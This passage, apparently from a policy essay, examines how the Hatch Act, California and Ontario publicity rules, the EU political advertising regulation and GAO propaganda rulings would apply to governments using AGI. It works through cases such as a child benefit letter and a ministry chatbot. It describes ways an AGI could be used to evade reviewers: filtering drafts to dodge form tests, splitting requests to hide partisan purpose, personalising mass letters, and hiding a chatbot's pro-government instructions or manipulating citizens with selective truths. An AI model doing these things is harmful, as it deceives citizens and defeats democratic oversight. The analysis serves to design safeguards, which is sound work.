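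The shifts in meaning were real but mostly concerned minor matters. OSC's different treatment of senior and junior people looks more serious. In August 2026 CREW urged the newly confirmed Special Counsel, Charles Baldis, to resolve long-standing complaints against senior appointees, including Noem and the White House adviser Peter Navarro. *Hatch Act complaints against Trump officials continue to pile up* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in mid-September that some investigations had gone on for nearly a year and that the Attorney General and the Transportation Secretary faced new complaints. At the end of the month OSC announced settlements with five federal employees (Office of Special Counsel, *Press Releases*).

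On 7 July 2026, The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, complained to OSC that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had spoken at a rally for a congressional candidate. OSC closed the case the next day. When the group asked for the file, it received 102 pages, 99 of which were its own complaint, according to *OSC Produced No Records Supporting Closure of Hegseth Hatch Act Complaint* (The Steady State, 2026). This is the complainant's account, and a quick decision can still be correct. But without any record of OSC's reasoning, outsiders cannot tell how it interpreted the Act.

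These changes make it hard to write the Hatch Act into a model specification. A system instructed to "comply with the Hatch Act" would follow whoever currently interprets it, so a government could give itself more freedom by changing the guidance. Fixed examples in the specification would be more stable, but they would also preserve mistakes, such as the 2024 ban on souvenirs.

### Staff time or government property

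The Act regulates people, and penalties such as suspension or a pay cut cannot be applied to an AGI. As the law stands, the Act therefore reaches the system only through the employee who uses it. An on-duty official who asks the AGI to write a campaign speech is engaging in political activity, just as she would be if she wrote it herself.

Suppose instead that she is at home at nine at night, logged in to her ministry's system. She is off duty and outside any federal building. The on-duty ban covers federal vehicles but does not list computers. Democracy Forward's complaint describes the ban as generally covering the use of "federal property", but OSC's list is narrower.

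The ban on misusing official authority may fill part of this gap. In a November 2020 opinion, OSC read the ban as also forbidding employees to use "agency resources" to affect an election. OSC attached that opinion to the Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Rescinding Advisory Opinions* (2025), so this reading survived the change of leadership. An AGI is plainly an agency resource. But the reading helps only where there is an election to affect, and it would not obviously cover an official who used the system to plan a party's internal reorganisation. Separate ethics rules, however, limit federal employees to authorised uses of government property.

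A rule written for an AGI could treat the system's work like that of a civil servant on duty and prohibit any task the civil servant could not lawfully do. Because an AGI has no off-duty time, the ban would apply at every hour and wherever the user was. The distinction between FBI staff and most other employees would disappear, because it mainly concerns what people do in their own time.

The main advantage of this approach is that it counts the work rather than its price. A campaign plan that would take a team of consultants a month would count as a month of public labour, even if the computing cost a few dollars. But investigators can ask a human employee about her own purposes, whereas an AGI may have no purpose except to do what someone asked. The rule would therefore have to refer to the requester's purpose, so far as the system can infer it.

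It is also not always obvious who counts as a federal employee, so OSC has had to issue separate opinions on personal services contractors, the American Red Cross, and several kinds of volunteers and temporary staff. The same question would arise for a commercial model that a ministry uses under contract.

The alternative is to treat the AGI as government property and its partisan use as unauthorized use. This avoids having to decide how far the system resembles a person. The rule could cover a leased model as easily as a leased car. Overseers could also check compliance in large part from a log showing which account made the request and who approved it.

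However, a property rule is weakest against the people who can authorise use of the property. Forrester was a senior official changing his own department's email settings, so a rule against unauthorised use probably would not have stopped him. The rule would have to bar every official from authorising partisan uses, which would again require a definition of partisan use.

A second weakness is that people can pay for the use of property. When OSC closed the Hegseth complaint, it wrote that the government had received a proportionate share of his travel costs. If an AGI were merely property, a governing party might likewise offer to repay its computing costs. The party could then get a first-rate campaign strategy for the price of the electricity, from a system its rivals could not buy.

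The staff-time approach is therefore better for deciding which tasks the system should refuse. Property rules still help with recording requests and finding the person responsible, who should face the penalty under either approach.

### Hidden, mixed and missing purposes

A purpose test works well when the request reveals the purpose. A request to "write an advertisement against the president's challenger" is directed toward a candidate's failure on any reading. The test can also cover attempts that would have achieved nothing, as it did with the Commerce Department employee, so overseers do not have to prove that an AGI changed any votes.

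People who want to hide their purpose can divide the work into separate requests. An official might ask an AGI for the opposition's voting record on housing, then for the most common housing complaints in twelve towns, and then for a short letter to residents of those towns. Each request has an ordinary public use, and only the sequence suggests a campaign. When human staff do the work, investigators can interview the people involved. In the AFGE case, Forrester's declaration to the court established that he had replaced the replies. With an AGI, a complete log of requests might be better evidence than anybody's memory, but a contract with zero data retention would leave no log at the company. A purpose test for an AGI therefore needs a rule about keeping records.

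Mixed purposes are sometimes easy to separate. The Education Department's reply usefully told people that an employee was away, but it also blamed Democratic senators, which was unnecessary for that purpose. The department's original template shows that the useful part could stand alone. Before sending anything, an AGI could check whether the message would still serve its public purpose without the partisan sentence. If so, the AGI can send the shorter version.

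This will not work for request (A), the letter about a child benefit eight weeks before an election. There may be no partisan sentence to remove, because the partisan advantage lies in the timing. The ministry may want parents both to claim the money and to be grateful by polling day. The Act's phrase "directed toward" does not specify whether a partisan purpose must be the only purpose, the main one or one of several. A stricter test could be whether the ministry would have sent the same letter on the same date if no election were coming. An auditor with access to the ministry's plans could sensibly apply that test, but an AGI that sees only the request could hardly do so.

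Many requests don't state a purpose. Request (E) asks for a file on a senator who is blocking a treaty and may run for president. OSC's advice on souvenirs depends on whether the person is currently a candidate, and this senator is not one yet. The file could still be directed toward the failure of the senator's party, or it could be preparation for a negotiation, and the AGI could not tell which from the request.

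OSC can wait for evidence because it investigates after the event, but an AGI has to respond when an official makes a request. It could ask the official what the file is for, much as Dellinger urged employees to check with OSC before they acted. The official could lie, and the system would often have no way of knowing. But the lie would be on record under the official's name, and it would be much easier to investigate than a request with no stated reason.

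Even an honest answer about purpose may not settle whether a request is allowed. Suppose a president asks for a forecast of which budget will be more popular in marginal districts (request (F)). He might truthfully say that he wants to know what people there need and would also like to be re-elected. The Hatch Act does not bind him, and the AGI could not use the Act's test of purpose to decide how to act on that answer.

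## Public information and campaigning

The Hatch Act's test depends on an official's aim, which a request often does not reveal. Laws on official publicity rely more on the message itself, because outsiders can read it. These laws have to distinguish informing voters from campaigning at public expense, though both may use the same facts. A government informs voters when it gives them facts they can use to claim a service, obey a law or judge a decision. It campaigns at public expense when it uses public money or staff to help bring about a particular result in an election or referendum.

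Courts and lawmakers have drawn the line in at least four ways:

- The *express advocacy* test catches only messages that urge people to vote a certain way.
- California has a *context test*, which judges a message by its style, tone, timing and audience taken together.
- Ontario has a *form test*, which judges a message by listed visible features, such as a party's name or colours.
- The European Union considers both whether a message is likely to influence a vote and whether someone designed it to.

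### Express advocacy

The US Supreme Court introduced the express advocacy test for private campaign spending in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to separate advertisements for or against a candidate from advertisements about issues. California's campaign finance rules list typical phrases of express advocacy, such as "vote for", "elect", "defeat" and "reject". They also cover a message about a clearly identified candidate or measure that, taken as a whole, "unambiguously urges a particular result in an election".

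A narrow test works badly even when the speaker is a private citizen, though it makes some sense there because a vague one could frighten people out of discussing politics. According to the Supreme Court of California's *Vargas v. City of Salinas* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in 2003 that issue advertisements and open campaign advertisements had served much the same purpose. An advertisement could condemn Jane Doe's record and tell viewers to call her, instead of telling them to vote against her. Campaign professionals testified that the most effective advertisements avoided "magic words" such as "vote against" anyway.

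### California's context test

In *Stanson v. Mott* (1976), a parks department had spent just over $5,000 promoting a bond measure. The California Supreme Court held that a public body may not pay for campaigning unless the legislature has authorised it in "clear and unmistakable language", a phrase from a 1927 case about a city-owned utility that had spent $12,000 on banners, windshield stickers and newspaper advertisements. The parks department could, however, give the public a "fair presentation" of the relevant facts. The court did not decide whether the $5,000 had paid for campaigning, because the case had not yet gone to trial.

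Under *Stanson*, judges must consider "the style, tenor and timing" of a doubtful publication. One example in the decision was a full-page newspaper advertisement that a school district had bought the day before a bond election. The advertisement announced a "classroom emergency" in large letters and listed reasons why the schools needed money, but did not ask anyone to vote yes. The state's Attorney General had still found it an improper use of public funds.

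The court went further in *Keller v. State Bar* (1989). The State Bar had sent an "educational packet" on judicial independence a month before voters decided whether six of the court's justices should stay in office. The court called the material "basically informative and factual" but still held that it was campaigning, partly because it included practical tools such as a form letter for finding places to give speeches.

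#### Vargas v. City of Salinas

The city of Salinas had a tax on utility bills that raised about $8 million a year, or 13 percent of its general budget. Residents put Measure O, which would have phased out the tax, on the November 2002 ballot. In July the city council voted on which facilities and services it would cut if the measure passed. The city then described the cuts on its website, in a one-page leaflet available at city hall and in libraries, and in the autumn issue of a newsletter that it mailed to all residents. Supporters of Measure O sued the city in October, and voters rejected the measure a month later.

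A lower court ruled for the city because none of this material expressly told people how to vote, and a state law from 2000 forbids local bodies to spend money only on express advocacy. The Supreme Court of California also ruled for the city but rejected this reasoning. It held that the law prohibits express advocacy but does not authorise everything short of it, and that campaigning still needs clear authorisation. Under the lower court's reading, Salinas could also have put up billboards warning that the municipal pool, two libraries and six recreation centres would close if Measure O passed. The court said it would "defy common sense" to deny that such billboards would be campaigning.

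*Vargas* kept the approach of *Stanson*, which sorts official activities into three classes:

1. Some are campaigning whatever their exact words, such as bumper stickers, billboards, television spots and door-to-door canvassing.
2. Some are plainly informational, such as a fair answer to a citizen's question or a talk on the department's view to a group that has asked for one.
3. For everything in between, judges consider style, tenor and timing from the standpoint of an objective observer.

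The newsletter was the most difficult item, since a mass mailing about a ballot measure shortly before the vote can easily be campaigning. The court noted that its timing was routine, because it was a regular quarterly issue and not a special edition for the election. Its style was that of any other municipal newsletter, and the same issue had a quiz about local birds. Its tenor was moderate. It did not urge residents to vote a particular way, and it included the tax's annual cost to the average resident. The court contrasted it with a 1992 New York state newsletter that accused Republicans of using "distortions and half-truths" about welfare.

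The court allowed Salinas to take a position on Measure O. A council that declines to adopt a proposal and puts it on the ballot has usually shown its opinion already, and it may state that opinion openly. The city also did not have to give its opponents space on its website or in its newsletter. But a public body may not use public money or staff to support a campaign.

The plaintiffs also complained that the council had deliberately chosen popular services for the cuts to frighten voters. The court replied that the council had the power to decide on cuts in advance, and that residents who disliked its choices could vote for other councillors. A test that examines only the announcement of cuts leaves a serious gap if a government has an AGI. Officials could ask it which cuts would alarm the most voters, adopt those cuts and then announce them in a moderately worded newsletter.

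Justice Carlos Moreno agreed with the result but doubted that the ban on campaigning still suited local government. Since 1978, Californian cities and counties have needed voters' approval to raise taxes, so they often sponsor ballot measures and have to explain why. He thought that a blanket ban might be "neither constitutionally required nor socially optimal". His argument is reasonable for bond and tax measures, but it does not justify official campaigning for candidates.

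#### Regulation 18420.1

The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Payments by State or Local Agencies for a Campaign Related Communication*, also known as regulation 18420.1, turns this case law into something closer to a checklist. It covers candidates as well as ballot measures. If a public body pays for a message that amounts to campaigning, the regulation treats the payment as a campaign contribution or expenditure, which the body may have to report. Factors in judging style, tenor and timing include:

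- whether the money came from a special appropriation for the measure
- whether the message fits the agency's normal pattern of communication
- whether its style matches the agency's other messages
- whether its language is inflammatory or argumentative

The regulation also counts indirect costs, including polling, research, software and computer use, so the cost of an AGI's work on a letter would be part of the payment. According to a comment at the end, the regulation does not authorise any of this spending, which may be illegal under other laws.

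Because the list of factors is open-ended and misuse of public funds can bring two to four years in prison, local officials have an incentive to avoid messages that come close to breaking the rule. *Ballot Measures and Public Agencies*, the Institute for Local Government's guide for these officials, recommends using ordinary channels and the ordinary communications budget, and having a lawyer review every message about a ballot measure. Salinas had argued that the test was so vague that it would deter cities from giving voters useful information. The court answered that many cases are clear and that a few hard ones do not make a standard too vague. That answer is fair for a city that publishes a few leaflets a year, but an AGI that drafts thousands of messages a day would face hard cases constantly.

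### Ontario's form test

Ontario has tried both a broad and a narrow test for partisan government advertising. Under its Government Advertising Act, 2004, ministries must submit many kinds of advertisement to the Auditor General before running them. Under the original, broader test, an advertisement was partisan if, in the Auditor General's opinion, "a primary objective" was to promote the governing party's partisan interests. The Auditor General could consider any factors that seemed appropriate.

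In 2015 the Liberal government of the day replaced that judgment with a list. As the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Review of Government Advertising* (2025) explains, an advertisement is now partisan only if it does at least one of the following:

- includes the name, voice or image of a minister or another member of the legislature, unless its main audience is outside Ontario
- includes the name or logo of a recognised party
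- directly identifies and criticises a recognised party or a member of the legislature
- uses, to a significant degree, a colour associated with the governing party

If an advertisement has none of these features and states that the government paid for it, the Auditor General must approve it, whatever else it communicates. She may not consider its accuracy, context or tone.

The Auditor General's staff still record which advertisements would have failed the original test. In the year to March 2025 they flagged nine campaigns costing $43 million, about 38 percent of the government's $111.9 million advertising budget. One, "It's Happening Here", said that more people than ever were working and "taking home bigger paycheques". Another described highway projects that the government had proposed but not yet started.

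Spending rose again the next year, to a record $114.8 million, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Review of Government Advertising* (2026). Three of the ten most expensive campaigns would have failed the original test. All three used the slogan "Protect Ontario", and together they cost $40.7 million. Pereira's *Ontario government ad spending at record high* (2026) reports that two more campaigns, on health care and affordability, would also have failed. Premier Doug Ford promised in 2018 to restore the old rules, but his government kept the new ones.

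These figures are good evidence that a government can spend heavily on self-promotion without breaking a form test, but much weaker evidence that the 2015 change caused the spending. Spending fell to $16.9 million in 2018/19 under the same rules, and the Auditor General did not flag the campaign aimed at the United States, which accounted for $40.1 million of the 2024/25 total.

The old test also produces disputable judgments. One of the flagged campaigns urged people to "Join the trades", and another told them more shops would sell alcohol. A ministry could plausibly defend either as useful information. Even so, an independent reader who is sometimes wrong seems better than one who must approve everything that avoids four features.

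The law has gaps besides its definition. The Auditor General does not review advertising on social media or search engines. Her examples of reviewable items include unaddressed bulk mail, so a letter addressed to a particular family would apparently not need review. If she does not reply within five business days, the advertisement counts as approved.

### The European Union's "liable and designed"

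The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets rules for labelling and targeting political advertising. Its definitions took effect in April 2024 and most of its other rules on 10 October 2025, as the law firm Osborne Clarke (2024) sets out. Under Article 3(2), a message can be political advertising for either of two reasons:

- A "political actor" sends it, or someone else sends it for one, unless it is purely private or purely commercial.
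- It is "liable and designed to influence the outcome of an election or referendum", or to influence "voting behaviour or a legislative or regulatory process".

Political actors include parties, candidates and every member of a national, regional or local government, so without an exemption nearly everything a minister published could count as political advertising. The regulation exempts "public communication that aims to provide official information to the public" when it comes from a public authority or a minister, unless the communication is "liable and designed" to have the kinds of influence listed above.

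The word "and" means that both tests must be met. "Liable" is an effect test, which judges an act by what it does or is likely to do, and "designed" is a purpose test. A popular benefit letter is liable to win votes, but it remains public information unless someone also designed it to do so. Under the preamble, authorities should decide this by considering the sender, content, language, audience, objective and timing, including whether an election campaign is under way. They may not infer the link to a vote solely from a message's actual impact. In practice, a Californian judge would consider much the same evidence.

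The European definition covers attempts to influence legislation as well as elections. The preamble protects press releases that announce a bill and explain the policy behind it. But a ministry that campaigns to build support for a tax reform before parliament votes, as in request (C), might well be producing political advertising. The difference between explaining a bill and promoting it can be very small. Simon warned in *We Need More Clarity on the Definition of Political Advertisement* that the vague wording could catch much of the public advocacy of civil society groups, and ministries face a similar uncertainty.

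The European Commission published non-binding guidelines before the main rules took effect, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*. A consultation draft of the Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) presumed that advertising from a political actor is political unless it is purely private or commercial. It listed ministries and members of governments among possible sponsors, who have their own duties when they commission political advertising from an agency. It also noted that the labelling duties do not apply to national authorities that do not provide advertising services as a business.

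Under the regulation, political advertising that an organisation produces in-house is subject only to the rules on targeting and delivery. A ministry that used to hire an agency could have its own AGI write and send the same material, and the labelling rules would no longer apply. The position of a company that supplied the model under contract would be less clear. The regulation excludes "computer services" that have no direct influence on an advertisement's content, but a model that writes the text does have such an influence.

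The regulation is also mainly a transparency law. Other rules govern the content of advertisements and the conduct of campaigns, so a message that loses the exemption may need a label but does not become illegal.

### The child benefit letter

Suppose the child benefit in request (A) starts in the month the letter goes out, eight weeks before the election. The letter gives the amount, the conditions and how to claim, and is signed only with the ministry's name. This version would pass all four tests. The table shows what would probably happen if the ministry changed only one fact.

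| Change | Express advocacy | California | Ontario | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry holds the letter back until a week before the vote | Allowed | Doubtful, unless it normally writes at that point | Must stop, unless it is time-sensitive | Some evidence of design |
| A minister who is standing for re-election signs by name | Allowed | Probably forbidden under a separate law on mailings | Forbidden | Still exempt if it only informs |
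| Only families in marginal districts receive it | Allowed | Doubtful | Allowed | Strong evidence of design |
| It adds that a named opposition party voted against the benefit | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Probably political advertising |

The Californian answers are the least certain, because the courts developed the test mainly for ballot measures and this letter mentions none. A judge might hesitate to find that a letter about a benefit "unambiguously urges" any result. A different rule covers the signature. According to the Institute for Local Government, California strictly limits publicly funded mass mailings from officials who are also candidates during the 60 days before an election. The ministry's letter, sent eight weeks (56 days) before the election, would fall four days inside that period.

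The Ontario column assumes that the ministry sends an unaddressed leaflet, since a letter addressed to the family by name would apparently not be reviewable. The result in Ontario depends heavily on small details of wording. The Act lets an advertisement use a member's title, so the minister could sign as "the Minister for Families" but not by name. The leaflet could also say that "some politicians" voted against the benefit, because this does not directly identify a party. During the 2025 shutdown, US officials defended the phrase "radical left" on similar grounds.

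The express advocacy test gives the same result every time. The result would change only if the letter told parents how to vote, and a competent official would never need to do that.

The change of recipients matters under both California and European Union rules, but neither set of rules settles the case. To decide, a reviewer would have to know how the ministry normally announces benefits. Relying on past practice is less of a weakness than it may seem, because the ministry's past letters are probably also the best available evidence of whether it would have sent this one with no election coming. Choosing recipients by their predicted vote raises further problems.

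### What an AGI does to each test

An official can also use any published list of forbidden features to learn what to avoid. She could instruct an AGI to make a letter as flattering to the government as possible without using a minister's name, a party's name or a call to vote. The system could write a hundred drafts, discard any that broke the rule and keep the one that test readers liked best. The result would pass both the express advocacy test and Ontario's form test. Ontario's advertisements suggest that people can already do this well without an AGI. An AGI would make it cheap enough to do for every routine letter, whereas today it is mostly worth doing for campaigns that cost millions.

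The context test is harder to evade with careful wording, but it depends on somebody reading the material. The judges in *Vargas* had one leaflet and one newsletter to review, and attached both to their opinion. An AGI could write a different letter to each of a million families, based on what each was likely to care about. It might tell one parent about childcare costs and another how long the benefit had been delayed in parliament. Every letter could be moderate and accurate, and the partisan pattern would appear only when someone compared them, which neither a family nor a human reviewer with five business days could do.

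A government could also change the usual pattern with which the Californian regulation compares an agency's messages. If a ministry's AGI wrote friendly personal letters to every household all year, one more letter before the election would fit the pattern. Reviewers would therefore need a baseline from before the ministry began using the AGI, or from comparable ministries elsewhere.

The three classes in *Vargas* would also be hard to apply to a chatbot. A fair answer to a citizen's question counts as information, and door-to-door canvassing counts as campaigning. A chatbot could be both informing and campaigning in one conversation if it answers a question about the new benefit, asks what else the citizen is worried about, and then explains the government's record on that. The exchange would begin in the permitted class because the citizen asked the first question.

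An AGI's log might make the design part of the European test easier to apply. Authorities now infer design from circumstances such as timing and audience, but the log could contain the instruction itself. If an official asked for the version of the letter that would most increase support for the governing party, authorities would have little left to infer. The log helps only if an independent body can read it, and officials who know about it will phrase their requests more carefully.

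For letter (A), a ministry could publish one approved text and let the AGI change only the family's name, the amount and the language, rather than have it write a million versions. Reviewers could then apply a context test to a single letter, much as the court did in Salinas. Where variation is unavoidable, as with chatbot answers, reviewers could read the system's instructions and a random sample of its output. They could also have a second AI system, which the government does not control, compare the rest.

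Ontario's list would still be useful as a first filter, because simple software can search a million letters for a minister's name. It fails only when it is the whole definition, because anything without the listed features would then have to be allowed. *Stanson* sets the opposite default for campaigning, which an AGI could follow fairly easily. The system should refuse any recognisable campaign work unless the official can point to a law that clearly authorises it.

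## Propaganda: party messages, self-praise and hidden sources

The laws of California and Ontario deal mainly with messages that openly come from a public body. A government could also use an AGI to write messages that hide their source. US federal spending law covers both cases. Every year since 1951, Congress has included much the same sentence in its spending laws, forbidding the use of public money for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" without its authorisation. The 2026 version also covers indirect spending, "including by private contractor", as Protect Democracy points out in *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda*. A department therefore could not avoid the ban by having an AI company do the work.

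Congress has never defined the phrase. When one member complained about this in 1951, a sponsor of the ban replied that Congress could "well distinguish between what is propaganda and what is educational matter". According to the Department of Justice's *Expenditure of Appropriated Funds for Informational Video News Releases* (2004), members had complained about official campaigns for "socialized medicine" and a farm plan, but also about useless pamphlets on vagrant cats. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, was left to define propaganda. In *Office of National Drug Control Policy--Video News Release* (2005), GAO admitted that it had "struggled to give meaning" to the ban while respecting departments' duty to inform the public.

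### GAO's three classes

GAO treats three kinds of material as propaganda:

- *Purely partisan material* is designed to aid a political party or candidate, or has no connection with the agency's official functions.
- *Self-aggrandizement* is publicity that stresses the importance of an agency, its officials or its activities.
- *Covert propaganda* is material whose official origin the agency hides from the intended audience.

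Bauer (2026) explains in *The Illegality of Trump's Taxpayer-Funded "Public Service Announcements"* that content defines partisan material and self-aggrandizement, while concealment of the source defines covert propaganda. An accurate message can therefore be covert propaganda, but an attack on the opposition under a ministry's letterhead cannot, because the letterhead discloses the source. Self-aggrandizement benefits an agency rather than a party, as when a leaflet calls the tax office the finest in the world.

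An agency that breaks the ban also violates the Antideficiency Act, because it has spent money that Congress never gave it. The agency must report the violation to the President and Congress. Officials who knowingly spend the money can face up to two years in prison.

### Television reports that the government wrote

In 2004 the health department sent television stations finished news reports about a new drug benefit under Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. A narrator hired by a subcontractor read the English script and signed off with "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." The stations knew where the reports came from, but viewers did not. GAO ruled in May 2004 that the reports were covert propaganda, but accepted that the same content would have been lawful with a label identifying its source.

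The White House drug policy office had done the same with reports that reached more than 22 million households. The office argued that it had labelled the videocassettes clearly. GAO replied in January 2005 that viewers had to see the label, because the office had made the reports for them and not for the stations.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, had rejected the May ruling within three months. It argued that a message with a hidden source is covert propaganda only if it also advocates a view, as propaganda does in the ordinary sense of the word. GAO's earlier cases fitted this reading. In 1986, for example, the Small Business Administration had supplied newspapers with editorials in favour of moving it into another department. But the Medicare reports described a benefit that was already law. The office considered them informational,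 whoever appeared to be delivering them, and noted that many agencies and members of Congress used similar videos.

GAO answered in *Department of Education--No Child Left Behind Act Video News Release* (2005), a case in which the same narrator had told viewers that a federal tutoring programme "gets an A Plus". GAO said that viewers need to know the source to judge whether a report is credible, so a report that hides it leaves out an essential fact. It also said that a report can advocate a view by choosing which facts to include. The first point is stronger because it would apply even to a balanced report.

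Congress sided with GAO in May 2005 by requiring agencies to identify themselves within any "prepackaged news story". According to an editor's note to the Justice Department's opinion, the new law supersedes that opinion. But a chatbot's answers don't fit the law's description well, so the old disagreement could return, and the Justice Department does not regard GAO's opinions as binding on the executive branch. If a model specification only told an AGI to obey the law, the government could pick the narrower reading, as with the Hatch Act.

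GAO has also had to decide when a private person speaks for the government. *Department of Health and Human Services--Contract with Maggie Gallagher* (2005) concerns a columnist who received $21,500 for brochures, a presentation and an article that an official signed. She also praised the President's marriage programme in her own columns. GAO found no violation, because the department had not paid for the columns. The commentator Armstrong Williams had a contract with the Education Department to promote its school reform in public, with no requirement to disclose the arrangement. GAO found that his paid commentary was covert propaganda.

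Propaganda can have a hidden source even when the people spreading it are not paid. In 2015 GAO ruled against a social media campaign by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to Protect Democracy, the EPA wrote a message that supporters could post, but the message did not identify the agency's role. The supporters presumably agreed with it, but their readers could not tell that a federal agency had written it.

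### Why "purely partisan" covers so little

The Education Department's contract with Ketchum, the public relations firm that produced the tutoring report, also paid for an analysis of press coverage. Ketchum scored articles on 23 themes, such as whether they mentioned that the reform gave parents more choice. One of its six reports included the theme "The Bush Administration/the GOP is committed to education". GAO could see only a partisan use for this information and held that the department could not spend public money to collect it. But GAO did not find a violation of the propaganda ban, because the analysis as a whole served the department's duty to inform the public and the partisan theme had added little or no cost. Protect Democracy lists the contract as an example of illegal partisan spending without mentioning that GAO did not find a violation of the ban.

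The class is narrow because GAO accepts an agency's claim that it acted "in connection with official duties" whenever the claim has a reasonable basis, and most agencies can find one. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security spent at least $51 million on advertisements thanking President Trump for securing the border, according to Axios' *2025's big ad spender* (2025). The department called the campaign a public service announcement "urging illegal aliens to leave". Because border enforcement is the department's job, that message connected the whole campaign to its official duties.

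Common Cause (2025), a campaign group, asked GAO to investigate the airport video that blamed Democrats for the 2025 shutdown. It cited GAO's description of purely partisan communications as "completely devoid of any connection with official functions". A month later Senator Warren's office (2025) asked GAO to look into the shutdown banners and email replies, arguing that some appeared to contain only partisan messaging. These messages are more likely than most to meet GAO's description, but an agency could still answer that the public needs to know why a service has stopped.

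GAO has good reason to be cautious, because a government could not defend its policies or answer attacks on them if any political content counted as a violation. But this does not justify excusing a partisan addition to a legitimate task when the addition contributes nothing to that task.

If low cost were a valid excuse, it would cover almost anything an AGI did, because the AGI's extra work costs so little. In enforcing similar restrictions, GAO has advised that no amount of spending is too small to be a violation and that even a retweet can count. Reviewers should judge an AGI's partisan task separately, as if an official had requested nothing else.

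### The advertisements of autumn 2026

On 23 September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections, the US government began to air television advertisements about President Trump. One showed him in heroic poses while a singer repeated "love me". Another, "The Final Battle", replayed his promise at a 2024 rally to "demolish the deep state". According to the Democratic National Committee (DNC), it was nearly identical to a Trump campaign advertisement, except that the words "Paid for by the U.S. Government" replaced the campaign's logo. CREW's *Trump's taxpayer-funded propaganda ads violate multiple federal laws* reports that the White House called the advertisements public service announcements and "clearly not political".

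The label meant the advertisements were not covert. Bauer, who was White House counsel under President Obama, considers "Love Me" plainly self-aggrandizing. But he doubts that it was purely partisan, because Trump was not on the ballot and the advertisement did not mention parties, voting or elections. He thinks the ban does address the partisan misuse in "The Final Battle".

The link to official duties was unusually weak here. Congress had provided the money to commemorate border security work, for instance with memorials and award ceremonies. The White House budget office approved an increase from $500,000 to $20.5 million on the day it received the request, according to Raw Story's *'Doubtful' judge buries a bombshell in ruling on Trump's government-funded ads* (2026).

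On 11 October federal judge Jennifer Rochon in New York ordered the administration to cancel any remaining advertisements, as CBS News' *Trump administration ordered to cancel taxpayer-funded TV ads* reported. On 28 October federal judge Loren AliKhan in Washington also temporarily blocked them, finding that the DNC would probably succeed in showing a violation of the propaganda ban, according to Law360's *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban*. On 25 November she declined to extend her order because the elections were over and the DNC could no longer show irreparable harm, but added that nothing in her opinion cast doubt on its likelihood of success. Her finding strongly indicates a violation, but the case is still open and there is no final ruling.

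The advertisements aired more than 2,000 times in their first week, well before either order. An AGI could write to every household before anyone could file a lawsuit, so a ban that relies on courts would often come too late.

The administration also argued that the time White House staff spent on the advertisements could not violate spending laws. Raw Story reported that AliKhan was "doubtful". If courts accepted that argument, a government could make the same claim about an AGI's labour, unless a separate rule covered the work itself.

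### An official chatbot on the government's record

The chatbot in request (B) would pass all three of GAO's tests if it identified itself as a ministry's, gave accurate answers and discussed only what people asked about. Telling a citizen how many homes have been built since the last election is informative, even if the number is flattering. Calling the housing minister tireless and visionary would be self-aggrandizement.

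If the ministry gave the chatbot an invented brand and left out its own name, GAO would probably find covert propaganda even if every answer were correct. The Justice Department's reading would also require advocacy. An instruction to favour the government's housing programme could count as advocacy, so a chatbot that hid both its source and such an instruction would probably be covert propaganda on either reading. A ministry would be repeating the Williams contract if it paid an AI company to have its commercial assistant promote the programme without telling users.

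A notice on the chatbot's home page would not always be enough. If a citizen asks the chatbot for a letter to the local newspaper and sends it under her own name, the newspaper's readers will not see the notice. The words are arguably hers if she asked for help expressing her own opinion. But if the chatbot offers, unasked, to draft a post praising the programme for her to share with friends, that comes very close to the EPA campaign. The system should not do this unless the post itself identifies the ministry.

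The case is harder if the chatbot names the ministry but conceals its instruction to favour the programme. It would probably fall outside GAO's class, which covers material that is "misleading as to their origin", because its origin is clear. But GAO wanted viewers to know the source so that they could judge how far to trust a report, and a hidden instruction also prevents people from judging this. People expect a press officer to defend the ministry, but they may think of a chatbot as more like a reference book. The ministry should publish the instructions, and the chatbot should describe them truthfully to anyone who asks.

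Finally, suppose a citizen asks how to apply for a housing grant, and the chatbot explains the procedure and adds that the opposition voted against the grant. The source is disclosed and the added sentence does not praise the ministry, so only the partisan class could apply. It probably would not, because the rest of the answer serves an official function, as most of Ketchum's analysis did. GAO's approach fails most clearly for a chatbot in this case. Checking whether the answer still serves its purpose without the partisan sentence, as with the Education Department's email reply, would catch the problem. The chatbot could say how all parties voted if asked, but should not volunteer it.

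### Whether disclosure should be the main requirement

An AI system can follow a disclosure rule without guessing an official's motives, and an auditor can check compliance by reading the output. The rule also leaves a government free to argue for its policies, though the government can expect to answer for any message it has to sign. These are good reasons to require disclosure whenever the system addresses the public, even when the material is factual.

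These reasons do not justify making disclosure the main requirement. The 2026 advertisements disclosed their source, and a judge still thought they had probably broken the law. The objection to using everyone's money for one side is just as strong when the government admits it. Chancellor Merkel made her remarks on Thuringia openly, and the German court held that the authority of her office was part of what made them unfair. An official label might similarly make a partisan claim more believable, though that depends on how people respond to persuasion by AI.

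Disclosing a message's source also protects only the people who receive it. Ketchum's report on the Republican Party's image went to the department that had paid for it, not to the public, so its source was not hidden from any reader.

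## Persuasion by AI

Request (C) is for the AGI to persuade doubtful citizens to support a disputed tax reform. A ministry could do this under its own name, with accurate facts and no mention of any party, and so satisfy most of the rules on official publicity. But the system might still use methods that no government should use on its own citizens, or it might simply be so persuasive that the governing party gained an unfair advantage.

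### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, as Simon (2026) puts it in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. *Manipulation* changes their beliefs or behaviour by misleading or bypassing their reasoning. Some researchers use "persuasion" for both and call the acceptable kind "rational persuasion", as in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026).

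Deception is the clearest sign of manipulation. A chatbot manipulates a citizen if it tells her that a tax reform will save her €400 when it will cost her €100. But it can also mislead her with true statements, for example by mentioning the tax cut that applies to her and leaving out the tax rise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises this worry even about purely informational messages, because someone has to choose which information to present.

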